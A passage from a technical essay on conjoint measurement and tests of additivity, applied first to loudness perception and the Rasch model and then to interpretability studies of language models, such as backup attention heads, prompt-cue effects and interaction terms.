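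Although the experiment was a weak test of double cancellation, the listeners' judgments did shape the fitted scales. These scales approximated power functions of sound pressure, with exponents from 0.41 to 0.61, close to the 0.54 that other methods typically gave. Random answers would instead have produced scales with equal steps in decibels.

For their own experiment, Gigerenzer and Strube adapted a matching method that Falmagne had introduced in 1976. Twelve listeners, including the two experimenters, each completed 836 trials. On each trial, a listener adjusted the level in the left ear until two pairs of tones sounded equally loud. The experiment tested two consequences of additivity:

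- **Cancellation:** compensating for a change in the right ear in two stages should lead to the same left-ear level as compensating for the whole change at once.
- **Commutativity:** compensating for two different changes in the right ear should lead to the same left-ear level in either order.

The experiment used two frequencies and two intensity ranges, which made 48 combinations of listener and condition. At least one of the two tests failed in 33 of them, while about five would be expected by chance. Only one listener passed both tests in every condition. Of the 46 significant failures, 38 went in the direction Gigerenzer and Strube had predicted from a model in which a much louder tone in one ear suppresses the softer tone in the other.

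The average discrepancies were 0.6 decibels for cancellation and 1.3 for commutativity, both less than the equipment's 1.5-decibel steps. Some listeners deviated in opposite directions, which lowered these averages. The results are good evidence that exact additivity fails when the levels in the two ears are far apart, but they don't show that a sum would be a poor approximation.

More sensitive methods have challenged additivity in other areas of hearing. In *Additivity of loudness across critical bands*, Hubner and Ellermeier (1993) also used a procedure based on Falmagne's to test whether loudness adds across tones of different frequencies. They found systematic deviations, which they attribute to the lower tone masking the higher one more than the higher masks the lower. However, Ragnar Steingrimsson and Luce tested the Thomsen condition for loudness in the two ears in 2005 and found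 more evidence for additivity than against it. Heene and colleagues note that Steingrimsson and Luce later argued for such tests because these tests avoid the redundant cases of double cancellation.

### The dispute over the Rasch model

A person usually answers a test item only once, so nobody can directly observe their probability of answering it correctly. The Rasch model assumes a form for these probabilities and estimates each person's ability and each item's difficulty from everyone's answers. Perline and colleagues presented the model as a special case of conjoint measurement and argued that it avoids the exact theory's difficulties with real data because it includes chance. On this view, if the model fits, the analyst has also found an additive scale.

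Their parole data show how a low violation rate can hide a clear failure. Domingue's software includes their two tables as examples, with notes that put the violations at about 9% for the parole records and 4% for a set of test results from Rasch. But two of the nine parole items change places:

| Share of former prisoners with a point on the item | Total score of 2 (47 people) | Total score of 6 (86 people) |
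|---|---|---|
| Fifth item | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Ninth item | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The ninth item is much easier for people with low scores and harder for people with high scores, which violates independence. The smaller of the two gaps is about three standard errors, so noise is unlikely to explain the violation.

Even a good fit may not establish an additive scale. Heene and colleagues cite studies in which the Rasch model fitted even though the observed proportions violated the cancellation conditions. They also cite a theorem by Suppes and Mario Zanotti that for any joint distribution of answers, some single hidden variable makes the answers independent of each other. From this they conclude that any model with a continuous hidden trait is equivalent to one with a discrete trait, so fit alone can't show that the trait is continuous.

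Michell's objection, which Heene and colleagues call the Rasch paradox, concerns the role of error. In an older model by Louis Guttman, people get every item below their ability level right and every item above it wrong. Such data give only the order of people and items. The Rasch model gets equal intervals by adding random error. In physics, reducing error improves measurement, but removing all the error from the Rasch model would leave only an order. The psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma denied that there is a paradox. Heene and colleagues reply that he mistook an argument about the form of the model for one about errors in the data.

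The paradox shows how much the Rasch scale depends on an assumption about error. Testing the cancellation conditions requires a weaker assumption, because they hold whenever the probability of a correct answer rises with ability minus difficulty, whatever the shape of the curve. The paradox doesn't prove that abilities lack a quantitative structure, since errors can carry information about distance. For example, people confuse two similar sounds more often than two very different ones.

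### A theory that psychologists seldom used

In 1992 the psychologist Norman Cliff wrote that psychologists had hardly ever used this theory, despite its reputation. In a review four years later, Luce conceded that applications to substantive psychological theory were limited and that researchers had "only seen the tip of the iceberg". But he also pointed to work on perception and decision making, and to a "cottage industry" of business applications. Heene and colleagues add that conjoint measurement provided the formal basis for prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options.

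Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, blames psychologists rather than the theory. He argues that mainstream psychometricians accepted that psychological attributes are quantitative without seriously trying to test it, and hardly recognized that it was a hypothesis.

The two complaints are compatible, since psychologists lacked interest in the tests and also had practical reasons to avoid them. A researcher in 1980 had no standard way to test double cancellation on noisy answers, and in 1996 Luce still saw no very usable theory of error for ordered structures with further relations or operations. The Bayesian methods came later, and the simulations suggest that they need large samples and a carefully built baseline.

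### Networks as subjects

Many of these difficulties come from using people. Levelt and colleagues needed more than two hours of a listener's time for each table and still had to assume most of the order. With a network, an experimenter can fill a six-by-six table in 36 runs per prompt, and the log-odds then give the result of all 630 comparisons without assumptions. The network doesn't tire, and one run doesn't affect the next. If the experimenter fixes the prompt and the replacement for each ablated component, repeated runs give the same logits apart from small numerical differences.

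An experimenter who reads the logits directly needs almost no theory of error for a single prompt, because any reversal larger than the numerical differences is a real property of the network on that prompt. Measurements this precise also detect reversals too small to matter, so the experimenter has to decide in advance how large a gap is worth reporting.

Most of the remaining variation is between prompts. Luce discusses a proposal by Dieter Heyer and Reinhard Niederée in which each person follows an exact algebraic rule and all the randomness comes from differences between people's rules. Luce found this very suspect as an account of people, whose own answers vary from one occasion to the next. The proposal is close to literally true of a network's logits if we replace people with prompts. This suggests testing each prompt's table separately and reporting how many pass, particularly since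 an average over prompts can violate independence even when every prompt is additive. The share that pass still has a margin of error because the prompts are only a sample.

Resample ablation reintroduces noise because it draws its replacement at random, so each cell becomes an average over draws. Generalizing from one trained copy to a kind of model also reintroduces noise, because it requires several copies trained from different random starting points.

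Noise from sampling answers takes the most runs to average out. An experimenter has to sample answers if the behavior is a long answer that someone must grade, or if the developer doesn't release the logits. With n samples and a probability p of the right answer, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). For a difference of 0.1 logits between two cells to equal two standard errors, each cell needs about 3,200 samples when p is near 0.5, and about 41,000 when p is near 0.98. A three-by-three table with p near 0.5 therefore needs about 28,800 samples for each prompt, while reading the logits takes nine runs.

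## What has been measured in language models

In 2026, several research groups published results from combining changes to a language model's internal parts or to its prompt. Most wanted to find backup components or predict the model's answers, so they measured interactions on one fixed scale. Some also published enough numbers for an ordinal check.

### Self-repair in the name-mover heads

Self-repair has been a research topic since 2023. That year Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the heads that GPT-2 small uses for the Alice and Bob task and documented the backup name movers. Thomas McGrath and colleagues described the "Hydra effect", in which ablating one component leads another to take over its role. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda described two mechanisms that need no dedicated backup. When a component is removed, normalization rescales everything else, and later parts that normally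 erase some of the component's output have less to erase.

Gong and colleagues removed the three primary heads and the eight backups separately and together, by setting their outputs to zero. These are the average log-odds of the right name over the wrong one:

| Log-odds of the right name | Backups on | Backups off |
|---|---|---|
| Primary heads on | 2.57 | 2.27 |
| Primary heads off | 2.29 | 1.27 |

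Removing the primary heads reduces performance by 0.28, removing the backups reduces it by 0.30, and removing both reduces it by 1.30. The mixed difference is −0.72. Once the backups are gone, removing the primary heads reduces performance by 1.00 instead of 0.28.

The joint loss is 2.2 times the sum of the two group losses. (Gong and colleagues report a ratio of 1.9 because they divide 1.30 by 0.67, the sum of the losses from removing each of the eleven heads on its own.) Erramilli measured larger losses for the same two groups but almost the same ratio, 2.3.

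The large interaction is between the primary and backup heads, because effects within each group are much closer to additive. The effects of removing the primary heads one at a time sum to 0.30, compared with 0.28 for removing them together. For the backup heads, the figures are 0.37 and 0.30.

Gong and colleagues also removed random sets of eleven of the model's 144 heads. They describe the effects as approximately additive, meaning that the damage from removing a set was about the sum of the damage from removing each head alone, but they give no figures. If so, the interaction comes from which heads they removed and not from how many.

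### An interaction that some rescaling removes

The four margins in the table satisfy independence, because removing either group lowers the log-odds whether or not the other group is present. An additive representation therefore exists. The two middle cells differ by only 0.02, and the margin without the primary heads varied by about 0.1 between samples of prompts, so we can't be sure which of the two is higher, but independence holds in either order.

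To remove the interaction, a rescaling must make the step from 2.29 to 2.57 as long as the step from 1.27 to 2.27, which means stretching the top of the range by a factor of about 3.6 relative to the bottom. Raising the odds to the power of 2.2 would do this, but there is no obvious reason to measure behavior that way. Converting the average log-odds to a probability between the two names makes the interaction look larger. The separate removals lower that probability by 2.1 and 2.3 percentage points, and the joint removal lowers it by 14.8.

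The interaction is technically removable by a change of scale, but it is large in logits. Adding the losses from removing each group separately therefore doesn't predict the log-odds after removing both.

Gong and colleagues also weakened the primary heads gradually. At each strength, they measured how much more the model lost when they removed a single backup, averaged over the eight:

| Strength of the primary heads | Log-odds of the right name | Further loss from removing one backup |
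|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.583 | 0.047 |
| 75% | 2.502 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 0.076 |
| 25% | 2.398 | 0.090 |
| 0% | 2.357 | 0.104 |

The value of a backup rises at every step as the primary heads weaken, and more than doubles overall. This is good evidence that the interaction isn't limited to full removal, where the network is furthest from its normal state.

The backup has only two levels here, so using five strengths doesn't make the ordinal test stricter. Running the backup at half strength as well would add only five combinations and allow ten tests of double cancellation.

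### Where the repair comes from

Direct logit attribution shows how the heads' contributions change when the primary heads go missing:

| Direct contribution to the log-odds | Intact model | Primary heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three primary heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

Removing the primary heads causes a direct loss of 2.52, but changes in the remaining heads offset 2.28 of it. The backups account for 1.11 of this offset and the other 133 heads for 1.17, so about half comes from heads outside the documented circuit branch. Some of these heads lower the intact model's preference for the correct name, and part of their change may just be that they lower it less.

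Therefore, even if all eleven name movers were put into one group so that the backups could compensate inside it, much of the compensation would still come from outside. The contributions of the group and the rest of the network might then not be additive.

Freezing experiments support the same conclusion. Removing the primary heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs produced a total loss of only about 0.85, far below 2.52, so other components must have been compensating too. Gong and colleagues also froze eight heads chosen by a gradient-based method, none of them a documented backup, which added a further 1.36 to the loss. Freezing eight random heads added 0.27 on average, with wide variation. These losses can't be added up to give the total repair, because freezing one head changes the inputs of others.

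Most of the backups' response remained when Gong and colleagues held normalization fixed, so normalization doesn't create that response. The average growth among other heads fell from about zero to slightly negative. But they measured growth in individual heads' effects, not the joint loss of 1.30, so we can't use their result to calculate what share of the −0.72 is due to normalization.

### Using the interaction to find backups

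Researchers can use the same comparison to search for unknown backup heads. Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows. They measure each effect by the squared size of the change in all the logits, after weighting tokens by their normal probability and subtracting the average change.

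When heads were ranked by their growth after the primary heads were removed, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure was 67% for the best gradient-based score from the intact model and 60% for ablating heads one at a time. The growth depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues picked, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the primary heads lowered the figure to about 40%, which is worse than chance.

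Real backups aren't completely dormant, however, so the intact model contains clues. Ranking heads by how closely their output size varied with that of the primary heads gave 93%, without removing anything. This measure takes little compute, so a researcher could use it to choose components for a factorial experiment. It can't replace the experiment, because two heads that are active on the same prompts may still have additive effects.

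The results are weaker beyond the name movers. Gong and colleagues repeated the analysis in GPT-2 small with four sets of heads and three forms of prompt for each. They compared the growth in each head's effect with how much the head repaired, which they measured by freezing it. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. A growing effect indicates interaction, but it seems to be a poor guide to how much a particular head repairs.

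They also tested eight other models using induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In each model, they removed four induction heads together with the ten heads whose effects grew most. This hurt copying 1.9 to 22 times as much as removing the four with ten random heads. The chosen heads might have mattered more than random ones anyway, so these factors don't measure interaction. In three of the eight models, removing the next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the ten whose effects grew most.

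### Removing a whole community of heads

Larger groups can have very large effects. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped heads without running the model on any text. The method compares the directions in which one component writes to the residual stream with the directions from which a later component reads. If W is the matrix by which the earlier component writes and R is the matrix by which the later one reads, their coupling is

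C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1. If the directions were unrelated, C² would average 1/d, where d is the length of the residual vector (768 in GPT-2 small). Between 70% and 89% of head pairs were far from this chance level, some above it and some below.

Strongly coupled heads form communities. One community contains all five induction heads and two of the three primary name movers, and ablating it removed 94.7% of the model's copying from context. Wang also found that deleting a two-dimensional part of the residual stream removed between 82% and 96% of this ability in six models.

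The 94.7% figure shows that copying depends on the community, but it does not show whether the heads' contributions add. It compares only two of the many possible combinations of heads, with the whole community on or off. The result could come from twenty heads that each supply a twentieth of the behavior, or from two heads that can each produce all of it alone.

The map may still help in designing a test. A later head can respond to an earlier one only if it reads what the earlier one writes, directly or through other components, so groups with weak coupling between them are natural candidates for additivity. Weak coupling doesn't prove additivity, because a weight matrix shows which channels exist but not how much a given prompt uses them, and effects can also combine through normalization. The communities also don't exactly match the heads' known roles, since the third primary name mover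 is outside the group that contains the other two.

### Fitting a sum to many ablations

Shah and colleagues ablated random sets of filters in an image classifier and fitted a score for each filter to the results, a method they call COAR (component attribution via regression). These scores predicted the effects of new ablations much better than scores from ablating one filter at a time. The gap is evidence that the filters interact, because if their effects had added on the scale of the classifier's margin, the single ablations would have predicted the joint ones perfectly.

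As with the OR gate, a fitted score depends on how often the experimenter switches components off. For the name movers, let x be 1 if the primary heads are off and 0 otherwise, and let y be the same for the backups. The loss in log-odds is then

0.28x + 0.30y + 0.72xy.

If each group is switched off in 5% of runs, independently of the other, the primary heads' score in the best linear fit is 0.28 + 0.05 × 0.72 = 0.32. If each is switched off in half of the runs, the score is 0.64. Switching off 5% of components at a time would hardly reveal the backups here. But 5% of the classifier's 22,720 filters is 1,136, so each filter in the set has many partners missing at once, and small interactions can add up.

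### Additive cues in a prompt

The parts that vary can also be pieces of text. In *Model Hypnosis*, Enric Boix-Adsera and Benedict Tessler measured how irrelevant details in a prompt change a model's answer to an unrelated question with two possible answers. They used four kinds of detail:

- which ten animals appear in a list, out of 200
- which of ten paraphrases a story uses for each of its 20 sentences
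- which typing errors appear in those sentences
- which values appear in 12 fields of technical data

They combined each of these with three questions, such as whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7, which gave 12 settings. In each setting, they ran 16 models on 12,000 random prompts and fitted one number to every option in every position, so that the numbers would sum to the log-odds. On prompts left out of the fit, the sum explained a median of about 75% of the variance, and the middle 90% of cases ranged from 54% to 93%.

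A fit of this kind doesn't separate true interactions from errors in estimating the numbers, and the animal lists alone require 2,000 numbers. A smaller experiment by Boix-Adsera and Tessler avoids this problem by allowing only two animals at each of ten positions and running all 1,024 combinations. They coded the two animals as +1 and −1, which let them write the log-odds exactly as the sum of a constant, a term for each position, a term for each pair of positions, and so on. The squared coefficients of all the terms except the constant add up to the variance of the log-odds.

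In Qwen2.5-7B, single positions accounted for 87.3% of the variance, averaged over 16 random choices of animals. Adding pairs of positions raised the total to 96.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B, single positions and pairs together accounted for 95.2%. The pattern was similar with 12 or 14 positions, and with paraphrased sentences instead of animals.

### The same share in the name-mover table

Measured by share of variance, the attention heads are about as additive as the prompt cues. Splitting the variance of the four name-mover margins in the same way gives coefficients of 0.32 for the primary heads, 0.33 for the backups and 0.18 for the pair. The single terms account for (0.32² + 0.33²) / (0.32² + 0.33² + 0.18²), or 87% of the variance, which is almost exactly the share for the animals. Yet in the same table, the sum of the separate losses falls short of the joint loss by more than half.

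The shares match because the first table spreads its interactions over many pairs, while the second has a single pair. The ten positions have 45 pairs, which together account for 9.5% of the variance, or about 0.2% each. A typical mixed difference between two positions is therefore only about 0.3 times the typical effect of swapping one animal. For the two groups of heads, the mixed difference is 1.1 times the average effect of removing one group. By this measure, the heads interact about three and a half times as strongly as the positions, so a share of variance is hard to interpret without knowing the number of parts.

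The share also doesn't show whether an additive representation exists. In Qwen2.5-7B, the part of the log-odds that the single terms don't account for has a standard deviation about 0.36 times that of the full log-odds. If the 1,024 outputs are roughly normally distributed, neighbors in the ranking are only about 0.006 standard deviations apart on average. The interactions are easily large enough to change the ranking, so an exact sum seems very unlikely unless a single rescaling accounts for most of them.

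That possibility can be checked by comparing the coefficients of individual pairs. Suppose the log-odds are a gently curved function of a hidden sum s = b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀x₁₀, such as s + cs². The squared part contributes a term 2c·bᵢbⱼ·xᵢxⱼ for every pair, so each pair's coefficient would be proportional to the product of the two positions' own coefficients, with the same constant for all 45 pairs. Much of the interaction would be removable if the measured coefficients followed this pattern, but not if two strong cues had no joint term while two weak ones had a large one. The total share for pairs can't distinguish these cases because it could be the same in both.

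All the fitted lists contained ten different animals. When *Model Hypnosis* allowed an animal to appear more than once, the sum generally predicted the log-odds less well. A second mention of an animal apparently has a different effect from a first mention in the same position.

### Two kinds of cue about one user

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, report that two kinds of hint about a user together had an effect well below the sum of their separate effects. They wrote conversations in which a user's remarks hint at race, gender or age, then asked the model to recommend five movies. A conversation with two kinds of hint contained two remarks of each kind. The comparison conversations kept one kind and replaced the other with neutral remarks.

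The movies' plot summaries were turned into vectors, and the shift in recommendations from a neutral conversation was measured as one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. In three models, the shift with both kinds of hint was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the shifts with each kind alone. Regressing the observed shift on the predicted sum gave slopes between 0.39 and 0.49, where additivity would give 1.

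This is weaker evidence of interaction than it appears, because a distance can't be negative and almost any change to a conversation will alter the list of movies. If rewording alone produces a distance of 0.2 and each kind of hint adds 0.1, the separate distances are 0.3 each and sum to 0.6, but the distance with both hints is 0.4. That is 33% less than the sum even though the hints add perfectly, because the sum counts the effect of rewording twice. Random variation in the separate distances would also pull the slope below 1.

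The mixed difference avoids the double counting because it includes the neutral case. Yan and colleagues calculated it for another measure, the share of recommended movies that OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled as associated with a particular group. For the first kind of hint in each pair, none of the 90 mixed differences was significant after correction for multiple tests, and their average was −0.0007. For the second kind, three of 90 were significant, all in one model. So the hints add almost exactly on this scale, although a test with 50 conversations per condition could have missed modest interactions.

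The study also contains a table on which we can check independence. These are results for Llama-3-8B, as changes from the neutral conversation. "Race labels" means the share of movies associated with any racial group, and "gender labels" means the share associated with either gender:

| | Race labels, female hints | Race labels, male hints | Gender labels, female hints | Gender labels, male hints |
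|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian hints | 0.120 | −0.012 | 0.144 | 0.112 |
| Black hints | 0.216 | 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.140 |
| White hints | −0.048 | −0.092 | 0.080 | 0.116 |

Yan and colleagues found a significant interaction on both measures. For race labels, switching from White to Black hints adds 0.264 with female hints but 0.096 with male ones. The order of the three rows is the same in both columns, and female hints give the higher value in every row. The table therefore has an additive representation, so a rescaling could remove this interaction.

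For gender labels, the order of the rows reverses completely between the female and male columns. Asian hints give the highest value with female hints and the lowest with male hints. If these six numbers were exact, no rescaling could make them additive. But the male column spans only 0.028, and the reported size of the interaction implies a standard error of roughly 0.03 for the difference between two cells in a column, so the order in the male column could easily be noise. A significant interaction shows that two differences are unequal, but showing that no rescaling can remove it requires reliable evidence that they have opposite signs.

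### An effect that reverses during training

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied repeated names in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training. They found reversals far too large to be noise. For a period early in training, the models fail the Alice and Bob task by preferring the name that appears twice. They later learn to avoid that name.

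The experimenters replaced the model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name with the state from a matching prompt that has a different name there. In the model with 160 million parameters, the log-odds of the right name were:

| Log-odds of the right name | After 2,000 steps of training | After 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal state | −0.753 | 3.790 |
| Replaced state | 0.200 | −0.333 |

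The replacement raises the log-odds by 0.95 in the early model and lowers them by 4.12 in the trained one. Further training raises the log-odds with the normal state and lowers them with the replaced one. Each factor's effect changes sign depending on the other, as in XOR. This violates independence, so no monotone rescaling could make this table additive.

The result doesn't depend on what the replacement contains. Random vectors of the same length changed the log-odds by 0.92 and −4.13 at the two stages of training. The reversal also appeared on 34 sentences with more varied wording, where the 95% intervals excluded zero at both stages. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, Dahiya and Blondin got a similar reversal just by changing the repeated name in the prompt, which raised the log-odds by 0.46 early in training and lowered them by 4.08 at the end.

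They attribute the reversal to two processes that develop at different times. Heads that copy the repeated name are active early, while a head that suppresses it becomes important only later. Early on, the suppressing head directs less than 1% of its attention to the second mention, compared with 93% at the end. Without suppression, information about the repetition mostly favors the wrong name. Later, the model uses the same information to identify which name to avoid.

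The experiment shows that the contribution of the state at the second mention, including its sign, depends on what later components do with it. It doesn't show that the parts of a trained model fail to add, because one of the factors is the stage of training, which changes every weight in the network at once.

Dahiya and Blondin also copied the trained suppressing head into the early model, which raised the log-odds by 1.60, from −0.753 to 0.849. In the trained model, replacing that head's output with its average lowered the log-odds by 2.66. The head helps in both models, so its effect does not reverse. The two amounts aren't directly comparable because the first is measured against the head with its early weights and the second against the head's average output.

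### Comparing the results

| Study | What varied | Scale | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Two groups of attention heads | Log-odds | Normal output to zero | Joint loss 2.2 times the sum |
| *Model Hypnosis* | Ten positions in a list | Log-odds | One ordinary word or another | Single terms carry 87.3% of the variance |
| Yan and colleagues | Two kinds of hint about a user | Distance between recommendations | Neutral remarks or hints | 28% to 38% below the sum |
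| Yan and colleagues | The same hints | Share of labeled movies | Neutral remarks or hints | Close to additive |
| Dahiya and Blondin | State at a repeated name, and stage of training | Log-odds | Normal or replaced state, early or late model | Effect changes sign |

The two rows for Yan and colleagues come from the same conversations, so they differ only because of the measure. The other contrasts are harder to interpret because several things differ at once. Swapping one animal for another leaves the network processing ordinary text, while zeroing eleven heads may put it in an unusual state. How researchers chose the parts probably matters even more. Boix-Adsera and Tessler drew their animals at random, whereas the name movers are famous because some of them stand in for others. When Gong and colleagues removed random heads, the effects were also approximately additive.

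We therefore can't assume that the name movers are typical of attention heads, or that the low interactions in random sets carry over to heads that researchers single out. Researchers usually want to explain the components that matter most for a behavior, and a backup would be most useful for those components. The interaction can be low on average across random sets but large in the circuit under study.

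Neither Gong and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues tested a cancellation condition, and most of their tables are too small to test anything beyond independence. The ten-position experiments in *Model Hypnosis* are much better suited to testing cancellation. Each produced a complete table of 1,024 outputs, read directly from the logits with no sampling noise. A linear program with ten unknowns could determine whether any monotone rescaling makes such a table additive.

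## Other rules of combination when the sum fails

If the linear program finds a contradiction, no sum can reproduce the order of the table's entries. The parts may still combine by some other simple rule, and the pattern of passed and failed conditions suggests which one.

### Keeping only the direction of each effect

The most permissive alternative still assigns a number to each level of each component, but allows any function F to combine them. An order is decomposable if changing one component's number, with the others fixed, always changes the value of F. It is monotonically decomposable if raising one component's number always raises the value of F. Addition is one such function, and so is multiplication of positive numbers.

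XOR is decomposable because switching either component always changes the output, but it isn't monotonically decomposable because the direction of the change depends on the other component. OR is neither, because switching one component makes no difference when the other is on.

Bouyssou and Pirlot explain that a complete and consistent ranking of a finite table is monotonically decomposable exactly when each single component is independent of the rest. The three-by-three table that failed double cancellation meets this condition, so it is monotonically decomposable. We can number the levels of both components 0, 1 and 2 and let F return the table entry for each pair of levels.

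The numbers only rank the settings of each part. We could replace 0, 1 and 2 with 0, 1 and 100 and adjust F to match, so we can't use them to say how much better full strength is than half strength, or to compare A with B. Predictions are also imprecise. If the experimenter hadn't run the middle cell of that table, we would know only that it ranks above the cells ranked 2 and 3 and below those ranked 7 and 8. Still, "this head always helps" is a claim about the network that could have been false.

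### Four rules for three components

In 1971 David Krantz and Amos Tversky described a family of rules between these extremes, which they called simple polynomials. Each rule adds and multiplies the components' numbers, using every component once. Apart from relabeling, three components allow four rules:

- additive: a + b + c
- multiplicative: abc
- distributive: (a + b)c
- dual-distributive: ab + c

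Nygren sets out which conditions each rule must satisfy. If all the numbers are positive, all four rules pass independence. They also pass double cancellation for any two components with the third held fixed, because the remaining table is then a sum or a product. Telling the rules apart therefore requires varying all three components.

Joint independence partly distinguishes these rules. Additive and multiplicative orders satisfy it for every pair. The other two rules guarantee it only for A and B, because changing C either multiplies the value of every A and B combination by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each.

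To separate the distributive rule from the dual-distributive one, we need a condition called distributive cancellation. Let a, b, c and d be levels of A, let p, q, s and t be levels of B, and let x and y be levels of C:

if (a, q, x) ≥ (d, s, y), (b, p, x) ≥ (c, t, y) and (d, t, y) ≥ (b, q, x), then (a, p, x) ≥ (c, s, y).

The proof resembles the one for double cancellation. Write each combination as (f + g)h, add the three inequalities and multiply out the brackets. Four products appear on both sides: f(b)h(x), g(q)h(x), f(d)h(y) and g(t)h(y). Cancelling them leaves [f(a) + g(p)]h(x) ≥ [f(c) + g(s)]h(y), which is the conclusion.

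Additive orders satisfy this condition as well, so a pass doesn't count against a sum. The corresponding condition for the dual-distributive rule has five premises and uses up to five levels of each component, which means a table of 125 cells. With positive numbers, the diagnosis runs as follows:

| Pattern | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| Every pair is jointly independent of the third component | All four, with a sum or product the simplest |
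| Only A and B are jointly independent of C | (a + b)c or ab + c |
| The same, and distributive cancellation fails | ab + c |
| The same, and dual-distributive cancellation fails | (a + b)c |
| No pair is jointly independent of the third component | None of the four |

As with two components, ranks can never separate the additive rule from the multiplicative one.

Small tables often fit more than one rule. In the earlier example, A adds 1 to the log-odds, B adds 2, C adds 4, and A and C together add another 2. These log-odds equal ac + b − 2, where a is 1 or 1.5, c is 2 or 6, and b is 0 or 2. But the rule a(b + c) puts the eight cells in the same order if a is 1 or 1.5, b is 0 or 1, and c is 1 or 4. A scales only C in the first rule but both B and C in the second, and we can't tell from the order alone which rule is right.

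The simulations by Emery and Barron that Nygren describes suggest that larger tables don't always help. The checks classified many nonadditive tables as additive, and they identified the right rule in only 23 of the 36 distributive tables and none of the 36 dual-distributive ones. A researcher who finds that the sum fails should therefore be cautious about naming the rule that replaces it.

### A gate that reverses two other components

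Components in a network can also have negative effects, and multiplying by a negative number can reverse the order of another component's effects. Erramilli mentions copy-suppression heads, whose action depends on what earlier heads have written. The MLPs of many current models multiply pairs of computed numbers, so one signal can change the size or sign of another.

Suppose a gate G multiplies the sum of A and B. A contributes 1 when off and 2 when on, and B contributes 0 when off and 3 when on:

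| Log-odds | Neither on | A on | B on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Gate at 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Gate at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate at −1 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −5 |

Switching A on raises the log-odds in the top two rows and lowers them in the bottom row. This violates independence, so the table isn't even monotonically decomposable. If an experimenter averaged over the gate settings 1 and −1, A and B would both seem to have no effect.

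But the failure follows the sign of the gate. The four columns have one order when the gate is positive and the reverse order when it is negative, and they all tie when it is zero. Measurement theorists call this sign dependence, and it replaces independence when multipliers can be negative. The experimenter can split the table by the sign of the gate, reverse the outputs in the negative part, and apply the distributive conditions to each part.

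The pattern also shows that the gate acts on both A and B. If it multiplied only A, a setting of −1 would give −1, −2, 2 and 1 across the columns. B would still help while A hurt, so the order would be neither the original one nor its reverse.

In the gated network, B's effect on the log-odds is three times A's at every nonzero gate setting, even though A's effect varies with the gate. The ratio of two components' contributions can therefore stay constant on the measured scale even when each contribution depends on a third component.

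### Interaction terms that always fit

Researchers more often respond to a failed sum by adding interaction terms. Let v(S) be the behavior measure when the components in set S are on. The Möbius expansion gives every set T its own term:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S), summed over all subsets S of T.

Economists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi. For two components, the term is the mixed difference. Adding the terms for all subsets of S, including the empty set, gives v(S) exactly.

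Suppose three components multiply the odds of the right answer by 2, 3 and 5, starting from odds of 1:

| Components on | Odds | Term in odds | Term in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1.10 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1.61 |
| A and B | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| A and C | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| B and C | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| All three | 30 | 8 | 0 |

The three-way term in odds is 30 − 6 − 10 − 15 + 2 + 3 + 5 − 1 = 8, which ties for the largest term in the column. Someone who recorded odds might report a strong three-way synergy, even though every interaction term is zero in log-odds.

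*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation*, a study of how small language models learn from large ones, applies the expansion to the words of a prompt.

This 2026 study cites a theorem that the terms match the model's output on every masked version of the prompt. The match holds for any table of numbers, even random ones, because if we work upward from the empty set, each new set adds exactly one term, which takes whatever value closes the remaining gap.

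The terms also depend on the starting point. Gong and colleagues start from the intact model and expand the loss caused by each set of ablated components. In the odds example, A's own term would then be 30 − 15 = 15 instead of 1. They prove that when other heads are removed, the growth in a head's effect equals the sum of all interaction terms that contain that head and at least one removed head. With three primary name movers removed, this growth is the sum of seven terms for each backup, so we can't tell from it whether the backup interacts with one primary head or with all three together.

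An expansion is testable only if it sets most terms to zero. With ten on/off components, the full expansion has 1,024 terms. If every term involving three or more components is zero, the remaining 56 must reproduce all 1,024 outputs, which they could easily fail to do. The claim must also specify the scale on which the terms are added, as the odds example shows.

Erramilli points out that more measurements can't fix a model that omits a necessary term, and treats pair terms as the smallest useful extension. But a set of ablations that is good enough for estimating single contributions may contain too little data on pairs. If each component is independently off in 5% of runs, two particular components are both off in only one run in 400.

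### Few large terms in language models

Several recent studies report that only a few terms matter. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats words or phrases in a prompt as the parts and masks them by replacing their embeddings with a neutral vector. It measures behavior as the log-odds of one target token against all others, and reports that a prompt usually has 50 to 150 interactions.

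*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the largest 3% or 5% of interactions nearly reproduced a model's output on every masked version of a prompt. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern across several models and datasets, with a few large interactions and a great many near zero.

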